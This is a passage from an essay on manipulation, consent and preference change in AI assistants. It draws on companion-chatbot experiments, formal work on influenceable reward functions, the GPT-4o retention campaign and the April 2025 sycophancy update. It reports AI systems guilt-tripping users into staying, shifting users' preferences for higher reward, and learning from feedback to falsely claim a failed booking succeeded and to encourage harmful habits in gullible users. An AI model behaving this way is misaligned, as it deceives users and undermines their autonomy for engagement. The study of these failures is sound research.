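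All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the plain one. The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment in which 1,137 people only read a short exchange and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
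| Wants to say "one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains of getting no answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

After the "one more thing" hook, users sent more than 14 times as many messages as after a plain goodbye, an increase of about three messages and 80 seconds. That is a small effect on one person, but a company would notice it across millions of conversations.

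The hook also carried the least risk for the company. People who read it were no keener to quit the app than those who read a neutral reply, while the pleading and the arm-grabbing put many off. Readers rated all five replies, including the hook, as more manipulative than the neutral one. So people can tell that the hook is manipulative when asked to judge it, but it doesn't bother them much.

De Freitas and colleagues asked the people who had chatted with Jessie how they felt when her reply arrived. In a statistical analysis, curiosity helped explain why the hook kept people talking. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words after all five replies, but not the extra time, probably because people wrote a quick protest and left. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of these effects.

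This analysis is weaker evidence than the random comparison because participants recalled their feelings afterwards. The second experiment supports its finding about curiosity. Among 1,160 people who received either the hook or a plain goodbye, the hook raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 and left enjoyment unchanged. It worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. The enjoyment questions asked whether carrying on seemed likely to be fun, so expected enjoyment wasn't why people stayed, but we don't know whether they enjoyed the extra minute.

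The most telling result for the argument from use to consent is what people wrote after a manipulative reply. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in about three quarters of them the participant said again that they were leaving. One wrote "You can't stop me". Others were courteous to a chatbot that had just described grabbing them by the arm, and one offered to come back after eight. If engagement is measured by counting messages, all of these replies count as engagement, even though many of them restated the person's intention to leave.

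### What Jessie can't tell us

Unlike Mara, Jessie's users said goodbye because a pop-up told them to, so some may have been happy to go on talking. They were also paid, and may have felt that answering was part of the job. Neither difference explains the gap between the groups, since both applied equally to the people who got a plain goodbye. But they could make the gap larger than it would be in ordinary life, where someone with a train to catch is less likely to stay and ask what the "one more thing" is.

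The effect could also fade with repetition. Nobody in the study heard the hook more than once, and users may stop asking about the "one more thing" after repeatedly finding that it was nothing of interest.

The experiments probably underestimate guilt. People had known Jessie for only fifteen minutes, and De Freitas and colleagues didn't expect much guilt after so short an acquaintance. Attached users can feel more. One interviewee told Hiniker and colleagues about a companion that often said things like "Don't abandon me". The user sometimes comforted it and sometimes pressed a button to get a different message, but then felt bad, as if ignoring what it had said. This is only one interview, but the user felt the kind of guilt that the experiment couldn't find.

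We also don't know whether anyone meant these replies to prolong conversations. De Freitas and colleagues show that the replies have this effect, but they leave open whether the replies come from training, developers' instructions or a side effect that nobody noticed.

### Does manipulation void consent?

Critics would have a simpler case against treating continued use as consent if all manipulation voided consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines consent, but they agree much less on which influences are manipulative.

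Manipulation doesn't always invalidate consent. If a friend flatters you into hosting a dinner, you might be annoyed when you realise what he did, but his guests still have your permission to be there. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply by Klenk and Hancock to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous. They think researchers have to test whether manipulative technology actually reduces people's autonomy.

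Under a narrower rule, manipulation voids consent only when it affects something decisive for the person. Dougherty has similarly argued that a lie voids consent to sex if it conceals a deal-breaker. On this view, if Mara wouldn't have answered the hint had she known there was nothing behind it, her answer doesn't amount to agreeing to a longer chat. Ines, on the other hand, joined her app to hear that her companion had missed her, so learning that the company had tuned that sentence to keep subscribers might not change her mind.

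The "one more thing" hook was evidently decisive for many of Jessie's users. At least three in four people sent nothing more after the plain goodbye, while those who got the hook sent between three and four messages on average. But innocent influences can be decisive too. Someone may walk into a bakery only because she smells bread, and she still consents to pay for the loaf. An influence can't be objectionable just because it is decisive, so this test only helps once we have some other reason to call the influence manipulative.

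Another approach is to treat control as a matter of degree. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, writing with Nancy King, place influences on a scale from coercion, which controls a person completely, to persuasion by reasons, which doesn't control her at all. Manipulation covers the wide range in between. Consent has to be substantially free of control, but not entirely, and whether an influence is compatible with it depends on how easily the particular person can resist.

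This fits the evidence well. A participant who answers Jessie's pleading with "you're going to stop existing lol" isn't being controlled. The same pleading might be very hard to resist for someone who has talked to a companion every night for two years. The view also explains why Tom's case is worse than Mara's, even if the message to him was more obvious than the hint to her.

The weakness of using a scale is that nobody can say exactly where on it consent fails, and the point differs between people. A company with millions of users can't assess each one's ability to resist, but it can detect when someone keeps typing after saying goodnight three times.

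The two views work better together. If Tom would not have renewed without the message, and his attachment made it very hard to ignore, the company has no good grounds for treating his renewal as consent. If either condition fails, the case against consent is weaker. Someone who finds the pleading irresistible but was about to renew anyway has probably consented, though she still has reason to complain about the pleading.

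### But everything influences people

A defender can object that this argument would count against all persuasion, since all persuasion influences people. Whatever an assistant writes in reply to "goodnight" will make Mara a little more or less likely to stay. Even Jessie's plain reply, which wished people a calm and peaceful day, probably made them more likely to leave. If no reply is neutral, it seems unfair to single out the ones that make people stay.

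The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the same defence of "nudges", small changes in how someone presents a choice. It answers with a story about a man on his way to a job interview in a packed subway car. He can't avoid bumping into people, but he also deliberately bumps a rival for the job out onto the platform just as the door closes, which he could have avoided. Similarly, an assistant has to say something when Mara says goodnight, but it doesn't have to pretend that she has forgotten something.

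The objection does succeed against critics who think that influence alone invalidates consent. Mara's provider hasn't wronged her merely by affecting when she goes to bed. Critics need to say what is wrong with this influence in particular, for instance that it gives her a false belief or exploits her good manners.

Even when the manipulation is too mild to void consent, timing also weakens the provider's position. Mara answers the hint after receiving it, so her answer can't have permitted the assistant to send it. At most, her answer could permit the next hint, and only if she knew what she was permitting.

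The second is that it takes less manipulation to spoil evidence of a preference than to invalidate consent. If a tailor flatters a customer into buying a coat, the sale may well be valid, but it is poor evidence that the customer likes the coat. Likewise, a provider might be entitled to treat Mara's late replies as freely given, but it still shouldn't cite them as evidence that she prefers long evenings.

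### Four replies to a goodnight

An assistant may simply be warm, writing "Goodnight, hope the dentist goes well" instead of "Session ended." The user can see the warmth but may not realize that it makes her more likely to come back. On Klenk's account, this might be manipulation if the company chose the tone only because it retains customers. Even then, it would be odd to say that the warmth voids her consent, because she can close the app without effort, and differences in warmth had only modest effects in the UK experiments by Kirk and colleagues. It would be different if the warmth led her to believe that the assistant had feelings for her and she stayed for that reason.

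Suppose the assistant asks whether Mara needs to leave by eight to make the dentist. The question gives her a reason to answer, and she can judge for herself whether the reason is good. The influence isn't hidden, and it doesn't distort her beliefs or emotions. Klenk's account gives a slightly strange result here. If the model asks such questions only because they kept people talking during training, then training favored them without regard to her reasons, even though this question happened to serve them. That might be a fair criticism of the company, but it is no reason to doubt that Mara answered freely.

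A guilt appeal is much harder to defend. "Please don't leave, I need you!" isn't hidden, so on Susser and colleagues' account it is at most a failed attempt at manipulation unless the user believes it. If she does, and the companion doesn't in fact need her, the plea has given her a false belief, which they regard as a form of manipulation. On Noggle's account the plea is manipulative either way, because going to bed is nothing to feel guilty about. Whether it voids the consent that follows depends on the user. The people who got this plea from Jessie stayed for only 42 seconds afterwards on average, so it can't have influenced most of them much. But if a deeply attached user stays after such a plea, that shows very little about what she agrees to, and if she pays for another year that night, the company should ask her again in the morning.

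Finally, suppose the company warns her at sign-up that the companion may plead with her to stay, that it doesn't suffer when she goes, and that she can switch the pleading off. She leaves it on. The influence is no longer hidden, and she has no false belief. She may even enjoy the pleading, as people enjoy crying at films.

This is an improvement, and it can amount to consent to the pleading itself. A warning without the switch would be worth much less, since she could refuse the pleading only by giving up the companion. But the warning may not make the pleading easier to resist. Joshi and colleagues argue that dark patterns can shape the decisions of people who know they are talking to a chatbot. A plea she found charming in January may be very hard to ignore by December.

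Her consent to the pleading also doesn't extend to whatever she does under its influence. A boxer agrees to a fight, but nobody should ask him to sign a contract while he is still dazed from it. If the companion pleads and the app then offers her an annual plan, her choice to leave the pleading on doesn't make the purchase any more voluntary.

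## Preferences that the assistant itself has changed

Suppose that after a year of long evenings with the assistant, Mara has come to like being kept talking. If the assistant just says goodnight, she feels let down. If someone asks her over breakfast, she says she wants the hints. Most of the objections so far no longer apply to her, because she wants what the assistant gives her in the evening and still approves of it in the morning.

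The remaining objection is that the user didn't want this a year ago, and the assistant may be the reason she wants it now. If so, giving her what she wants can't by itself justify having made her want it. Otherwise any influence would be justified as long as it worked, and a company would have a better excuse the more thoroughly it reshaped its customers' tastes.

Assistants can probably change what people want. In the trials by Kirk and colleagues, using a relationship-seeking AI for a month made people rate themselves more likely to seek AI companionship later.

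### Sour grapes and new selves

The philosopher Jon Elster discussed a similar problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive if a person has unknowingly adjusted it to fit what is available. If we judge a society only by how well it satisfies people's wants, the fox loses nothing when he is denied the grapes, because he no longer wants them. Elster rejected this conclusion, since the fox stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them.

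Jon Elster didn't object to all changes of taste. People learn from experience, and some deliberately train themselves to want different things, which he called character planning. One way to tell these changes from adaptation is to put the grapes in the fable within the fox's reach. A fox who had adapted would probably want them again, while one who had eaten grapes and disliked them would still refuse.

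Mara differs from the fox because nobody has taken anything away from her. The lonely man who talks to a companion app every night is more like the fox. If he stops missing friends, he will be more satisfied, whether he has decided that they aren't worth the trouble or has just given up hope.

L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), considers choices that change the person who makes them, such as having a child or, in her best-known example, becoming a vampire. Nobody can know beforehand what being a vampire is like. All the vampires recommend it, but they have vampire values, so it is unclear how much weight a human should give their advice. Paul suggests that we can still choose such a life because we want to discover what it is like and who we would become. This account fits Ines, who signed up for an attachment she couldn't imagine, but Mara never faced such a choice.

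Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) treats a person's past, present and future selves a little like members of a group, whose values she should weigh against one another. Someone choosing between two careers may know that each job will gradually give her the values that suit it. It is hard to say how much weight each self deserves, especially when the decision determines which future self will exist. Pettigrew's chooser at least decides for herself. Mara's case is more difficult because a company partly decides what she will value next year, and it may earn more if she comes to hold some values rather than others.

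### When the scorer changes

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this problem. It starts from the Markov decision process, a standard model of an AI system that acts step by step. The model has a set of states s, a set of actions a, the probability that each action leads to each next state s′, and a reward function R(s, a, s′) that scores every step and never changes. The system looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score.

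Their dynamic-reward version adds θ, which stands for everything in the person's mind that affects her scoring, including her preferences, beliefs and moods. The score becomes R_θ(s, a, s′), and the system's action now influences both the next state and the next θ:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

An assistant's action can change the preferences the user will use to score its next action. This causes no trouble if a single policy is best according to every set of preferences θ she could come to have. Otherwise, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous, and nobody can say which policy is best without first deciding which preferences count.

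Here is an example with made-up numbers. At first, Mara scores a plain "goodnight" 5 and a hook, such as an empty hint about Thursday, 0. The first hook turns her into a later self, who scores a plain reply 2 and a hook 9. Suppose we score each reply as it happens, using the Mara who receives it:

| Rounds | Plain replies only | Hooks only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 9 |
| 3 | 15 | 18 |

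A system that maximises the total score over two rounds will leave Mara's preferences as they are, but one that maximises it over three rounds will change them, because the high scores after she changes more than make up for the first hook. This doesn't require any intention to manipulate her.

When each self scores all three rounds, the early Mara prefers plain replies by 15 to 0, and the later Mara prefers hooks by 27 to 6. Each approves of the policy that produced her. The later Mara's approval may be sincere, but she would have given it whether or not the change was good for her, so it isn't evidence either way.

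In the paper's own example, an AI system can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob scores the first step −100 and each later step +100, so influencing him yields a net gain from the third step. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible selves and can't return to the first. A system that maximises the scores she gives at each step will change her if it plans far enough ahead and her long-run average score after the change can exceed the best average available without it. In Mara's case, the average is 9 with the change and 5 without it.

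It may be wrong to add the two Maras' scores together, because the later Mara may just mark more generously, so that her 9 means no more than the early Mara's 5. That is a good reason not to read 18 as proof that hooks made her better off, but a system trained on the total would still add the scores.

Making the system plan less far ahead doesn't reliably help. It would protect the early Mara here, but a short-sighted system favours misleading headlines, because their benefits are immediate and the loss of trust comes later. A system that plans only for the next reply would also keep giving hooks to the later Mara, who scores them 9 against 2.

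Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table applies them to Mara over three rounds, starting from her early self and treating the plain reply as the assistant doing nothing to change her:

| Objective | Whose scores count | Choice for Mara | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Whoever she is at each reply | Hooks, 18 to 15 | Rewards turning her into someone who gives higher scores |
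| Final reward | Whoever she is at the end | Hooks, 27 to 15 | Ignores what she wanted before |
| Initial reward | Her first self | Plain, 15 to 0 | Can lock in her first preferences |
| Natural shifts | The selves she would have become anyway | Plain, 15 to 0 | Gives up on helping her improve |
| Constrained real-time | Whoever she is at each reply, with no influence allowed | Plain | May permit almost nothing |
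| Myopic | Her current self, one reply at a time | Plain, 5 to 0 | Still allows quick tricks |
| Privileged | One self chosen as correct | Depends on the self | Someone has to choose |
| ParetoUD | All her possible selves, none of whom may do worse than under inaction | Plain | Inaction may be the only option left |

Plain replies do well here partly because the example is so simple. If the designers first asked Mara for her preferences after the first hook, hooks would beat plain replies by 27 to 6 under the initial-reward objective. The ParetoUD result (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability") also depends on what counts as inaction. If the alternative is no assistant at all, and both Maras score that 0, hooks pass because the early Mara's total for them is also 0, which is no worse than having no assistant.

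The paper finds that every objective it considers either encourages unwanted influence in some cases or is too cautious to be useful, and it suggests there may be no straightforward solution. Its toy examples show that an objective can fail, but not how often a real assistant changes anyone's preferences.

### The same numbers for a piano teacher

Suppose a girl rates an afternoon of pop songs 5 and an afternoon of Bach 0. Her piano teacher starts her on Bach, and soon she rates pop songs 2 and Bach 9. The numbers are the same as Mara's, but few parents would object to what the teacher did.

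Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own examples. Changing the story while keeping the mathematics can change our view of the influence, so we can't judge from the scores alone whether it was legitimate. They add that in teaching and therapy, beneficial influence may be the main reason to have the system.

Friends change our preferences too. Someone who spends her Sundays with a birdwatcher may come to like birds, and her interest is real even though a friend influenced it. So critics of assistants can't object merely because Mara's tastes changed in conversation.

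They need to point to a difference in how the change came about. The piano teacher has the parents' agreement and can explain what is good about Bach. If she teaches well, the girl will eventually play without her. The birdwatcher likes company, but she doesn't earn more when her friend stays longer in the hide. An assistant can be like either of them. If a year of conversations has taught Mara to think through her week aloud, and she now enjoys it, she has learned something. But the piano teacher isn't a good comparison if the empty hints have only got Mara used to staying.

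### Which preferences should count?

Deferring to a person's original preferences seems safe because it removes the assistant's reward for changing her mind, but it also disregards the good reasons people often have to change their minds. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot keeps encouraging those patterns, even though he would have come to question them. Deferring to original preferences can even change a person for the worse. In another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, an assistant pushes a man to fulfil his ambition of becoming a poet, and he turns out to hate being one.

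The user's last self has hindsight, but letting that self decide rewards an assistant for changing the user into someone who approves of it. In the paper's opening example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than holding her to her plan. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt and is happy with the assistant, although her earlier self might have been horrified.

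A third option is to ask what the person would want if she knew more and had thought harder. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a partial solution. It works well when a preference rests on a mistake. If Mara likes the hints only because she thinks they catch real omissions, she would want the empty ones dropped if she knew more. But if she knows everything about the hints and still enjoys them, her new preference is no less informed than her old one, and Tan and colleagues see no sense in which such a change makes a person more or less rational.

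Others look at how the preference changed instead of choosing between a person's earlier and later selves. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, point out that people have preferences about how their preferences form, as well as what they are. They cite an argument that unconscious influence is wrong because it leaves a person with preferences whose origin she can't correctly understand. On that view, manipulation and induced addiction are unacceptable, while learning and Elster's character planning are fine. Tan and colleagues would hold a general-purpose assistant to the ideal of a good assistant, who lets a person's values grow through exploration and reflection, without manipulation.

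Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, try to write such standards down as constraints on the system:

- It shouldn't set a person's short-term wants against her longer-term goals and values.
- She should still endorse the course of events when she looks back on it.
- It shouldn't change her preferences too much or too fast.
- It shouldn't increase the factual errors on which her preferences depend.
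- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

To measure how much a system changes someone, they compare her expected preferences at time t under the system's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t])

Here d is some measure of distance. They cap both Δ(t) at each step and its sum over time. The cap on the sum matters because small nudges every evening can add up to a large change over a year.

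Kanwal and Tran criticise ParetoUD because doing nothing always passes its test of unambiguous desirability. This is slightly unfair, since ParetoUD also rejects doing nothing if another policy that passes the test is better for at least one self and worse for none. But their approach allows more room for good influence.

Its weakness is that somebody has to choose the limits. A cap on the amount of change can't separate the piano teacher's influence from that of the hooks, since the teacher may well change the girl more than any assistant has changed Mara. Kanwal and Tran suggest that a human tutor might be the right baseline in education. The baseline for a companion app is less obvious, and a company that could choose its own would have a strong incentive to pick a clingy friend. Kanwal and Tran leave the limits and the baseline open, and they concede that comparing a system with no intervention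 isn't good enough for people whose preferences already reflect addiction or other harm. The last self still does the looking back, so that constraint needs the others to keep the assistant from shaping the person who judges it.

Even so, looking at the process seems the most promising approach, because the dispute is about how the preference was formed. It can also give a definite answer without ranking the two Maras. An empty hint makes Mara believe her list is incomplete when it isn't, which breaks the rule about factual errors even if she later comes to like hints.

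### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

The campaign to keep GPT-4o is the best real-world test of these ideas so far. OpenAI released the model in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default for 451 days, until GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the GPT-5 launch demonstration. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers.

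In late September, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model when a conversation turned sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had selected. Campaigners then also complained that they had explicitly chosen GPT-4o but were sometimes talking to a different model.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT two weeks later, and it did so on 13 February. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that newer models had the improvements in personality and creative work that users had asked for.

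*下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), describes how the campaign continued with a vigil outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, where more than thirty people brought hundreds of paper cranes. By 11 October, 23,930 people had signed a petition to keep GPT-4o available. Some campaigners now asked only that OpenAI publish the trained model so that others could run it, or at least promise not to delete it.

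In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the campaign. About 27% expressed attachment to the model and 13% described depending on it, for example in their work; some posts did both. One person called GPT-4o "my partner in my creative business". A student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Others mostly wanted a choice, including one who wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

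Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and classified them with a language model. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or the relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could give two reasons. Wu is still checking how reliable the classifications are, and has so far checked only the reasons, in a sample of 200 posts, with moderate to fairly good agreement.

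The campaign is much stronger evidence of what people want than continued use. The campaigners stated their preference in words and went to some trouble to do so. Many had used both models and could compare them, whereas Mara has never had an alternative to compare her long evenings with. Some still wanted GPT-4o eight months after OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT, when it was no longer prompting them every evening. We would expect a passing habit to have faded by then.

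The break wasn't complete, though, because developers could still reach GPT-4o outside ChatGPT. One long-time campaigner had a live video conversation with it in October. Wu found that posting gradually declined after the retirement, but people may have stopped because they no longer cared or because they had lost hope.

The more serious doubt is that the assistant itself may have shaped the preference. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes GPT-4o as known for a "people-pleasing communication style". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a paper that tests users' claims about GPT-4o's successors, cites a researcher's warning that an emotionally attuned model can lead its users to oppose its retirement. Like the later selves in the worked example, the campaigners may be judging the model by preferences it produced in them.

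The petition's signers may also just have liked a good product. Someone who had always wanted a warm, playful writing partner would have signed the same petition as someone the model had gradually made dependent. To tell them apart, we would need to know what they wanted before they used GPT-4o, and nobody seems to have recorded that. The reasons they gave suggest that both kinds of user signed.

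The numbers are also contested. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, and people who switched to GPT-5 without complaint had no reason to post. Campaigners called the 0.1% figure misleading because ChatGPT kept moving people to GPT-5 automatically and free users couldn't select GPT-4o. That is a good objection, since few people undo a default every day. With more than 900 million weekly users, even 0.1% could mean several hundred thousand people.

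Some critics treated the attachment as a reason to ignore the demand. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" in November 2025 and hoped it would die soon. Among the posts that made specific demands, 13% objected to stigma, such as portrayals of users as addicted or delusional. Those users had a point, because a preference can have a dubious origin and still belong to the person who has it. A man whose parents bullied him into playing the violin may love it at forty, and it would be cruel to take it away on the grounds that they shouldn't have bullied him.

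The campaign is good evidence that these users valued GPT-4o and lost something when it was withdrawn. It doesn't show that they agreed to become attached, or that whatever made them attached was acceptable. Anyone who dismisses their petition as a product of the model's influence should be equally suspicious of the messages they sent while using the model, including when a company counts those messages as a sign of satisfaction.

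OpenAI says that feedback from users who wanted GPT-4o back "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offer settings for warmth and enthusiasm. That may be a considerate response to people who had lost something they liked, but it also means that OpenAI designed the newer models partly around preferences that GPT-4o may have helped to form.

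## Engagement and approval as training signals

Companies can use people's reactions to train and choose their models, so anyone who presses a thumbs-up button, picks the better of two replies or comes back the next day may influence how an assistant behaves. The same evenings that someone might cite as evidence that Mara likes how the assistant treats her may therefore also help determine how it treats her next month.

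### How a reaction reaches the model

A language model that has only learned to predict text isn't yet a good assistant, so OpenAI trains it further, as *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes. The company first trains the model on ideal replies written by people or existing models. Then it has the model write responses to a prompt, rates them, and adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely. Researchers call this second step reinforcement learning, and they call the ratings rewards.

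Nobody can hire enough people to rate every practice reply, so developers often train a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings. It usually learns from comparisons. A person reads two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. The reward model gives each reply a score, r, and a standard formula turns the two scores into the chance that a person would pick reply A over reply B:

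P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the two replies score equally, the predicted chance that a person chooses A is 50%, and if A scores one point more, it is about 73%. Developers adjust the reward model until these chances fit people's actual choices as well as possible. Then they train the assistant to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

So the assistant learns from a prediction of which reply people would pick, and people pick soon after reading. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, note that most of these datasets capture short-term preferences, which may differ from people's long-term interests. For example, Mara can pick a reply on Wednesday night that leaves her tired on Thursday.

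The people who compare replies have mostly been paid annotators. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, write that companies are increasingly interested in users' own feedback because it is free and because a model that satisfies users is good for business. Users mostly give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to a single reply, without seeing an alternative, but some training methods can use the replies rated this way as good and bad examples.

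Before launching an update, OpenAI also runs an A/B test, in which it gives the update to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of people on the current version. The test doesn't train the model, but it can have a similar effect. If a company keeps whichever version people use more, update after update, its assistant will drift towards whatever keeps people using it, even if engagement is never rewarded in training.

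### Approval, length and return visits

Users' reactions can mean quite different things. On a typical evening, Mara might produce all of these signals:

| Signal | What Mara does | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of one reply | Gives her finished list a thumbs-up | The reply flattered her |
| Length of use | Sends sixteen more messages after the list | An empty hint, or an assistant that keeps misunderstanding her |
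| Return visits | Opens the app again the next day | Habit, or not wanting to tell a rival assistant about her dentist |

A company that looked at her record would see a very satisfied customer, although the assistant may have been useful only for the first four exchanges.

OpenAI has said it uses approval both in training and in A/B tests. Its post *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. The post says OpenAI cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. However, its A/B tests also compare "usage patterns", which could include conversation length.

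The developers of at least one companion app, Chai, have openly tried to make conversations longer. Irvine and colleagues (2023), whom Williams and colleagues cite, measured their chatbot's success by average conversation length. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, but this alone doesn't show that it trains on them.

### An experiment without real users

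Williams and colleagues tested what happens when a developer trains an assistant on users' approval and some users approve of bad replies. They used one language model to simulate the users and another, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, as the assistant. Its maker had already trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to behave safely. In each round, the assistant talked to the simulated users, and the researchers trained it on the conversations that got an especially good or bad reaction.

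They tried this in four settings:

- Users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs. The assistant learned to encourage them.
- Users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed, which they couldn't see. The assistant learned to tell them that the booking had gone through, or to put them off the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.
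- Users were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- Users asked about politics. The assistant learned to agree strongly with their opinions, however extreme.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme with further training. The booking setting is perhaps the most worrying. Users there approved of the reply because they believed it, and almost anyone would have done the same.

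In these runs, every simulated user rewarded bad replies, which is unrealistic for therapy because many people would rather hear a hard truth. The researchers therefore reran the therapy setting with a mix of users, only some of whom were "gameable", meaning that their background notes implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when just 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to give everyone else appropriate advice.

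To see why such a small group can matter, imagine 1,000 users, of whom 20 give a thumbs-up only if the assistant encourages them to do something harmful. The other 980 give one only for good advice. An assistant that advises everyone well gets 980 thumbs-up, and one that encourages everyone to do something harmful gets 20. An assistant that can tell the two groups apart and gives each the response it rewards gets all 1,000, so the company would see its approval rate rise from 98% to 100%.

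The manipulation was also hard to prevent. Mixing ordinary safety training into each round did little to reduce it, even when safety training made up three quarters of the data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, though, the assistant stopped lying about the booking and learned to talk people out of making one. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often did not flag the manipulative models.

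The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often it would happen with real people. The researchers created simulated users who would reward bad replies, and they acknowledge that the setting with the uncertain users is unrealistic. They also trained the assistant on approval over one or two exchanges. When they tried up to ten, the training was too unstable to produce noticeably more harm. So we learn little from the experiment about what an assistant would do if a company trained it on return visits over months.

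Wen and colleagues tested some of this on people at around the same time. In their study, which Williams and colleagues cite, training on human ratings taught models to mislead their raters on factual and coding questions. The simulated users also illustrate a problem with treating approval as consent, because the satisfaction of 980 users can't give anyone permission to manipulate the other 20.

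### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI soon had a similar problem with real users. It began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The company published a fuller account on 2 May.

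According to that account, OpenAI had combined several changes, including ones involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, that each looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small example with invented scores shows how this could work. Suppose the company adds up two signals, its main one and users' thumbs, and trains the model towards the reply with the higher total:

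| Reply | Main signal | Thumbs | Total if thumbs count for 20% | Total if thumbs count for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 6 | 4 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Flattering | 4 | 8 | 4.8 | 5.6 |

Neither signal changes its verdict on either reply. But when thumbs count for more, the flattering reply overtakes the honest one.

OpenAI could have caught the problem before launch. Some of its expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", and some worried about its tone and style. But none of them explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI's launch process didn't test for it. The other tests mostly looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update over a few employees' misgivings despite these results, and it chose to launch.

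OpenAI now calls the launch the wrong decision. At the time it must have looked like respect for users, and anyone who, like Zuckerberg, trusts users by default would probably have launched too. But the A/B test wasn't set up to show whether people liked the replies because the model was flattering them, only whether they liked them.

By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began returning all users to the earlier version, which took about a day. It also promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to treat bad behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the A/B tests look good.

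OpenAI kept using feedback from users and said it would give much more weight to their long-term satisfaction. User feedback had helped alert the company to the problem that weekend. A thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, so a developer who ignored users altogether would make worse assistants.

We also can't be sure how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings mattered. OpenAI describes its diagnosis as an early assessment and hasn't published an experiment that removed only those ratings. But the episode shows, as Williams and colleagues couldn't, that favourable reactions from real users can help a bad update reach hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI noticed within days because the flattery was so widespread. If the model had flattered only the most dependent 2% of users, OpenAI might have taken much longer to notice.

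### Advice that people like

Other researchers have since tested whether people generally approve of sycophantic advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) first measured how common such advice is. The researchers gave 11 models posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

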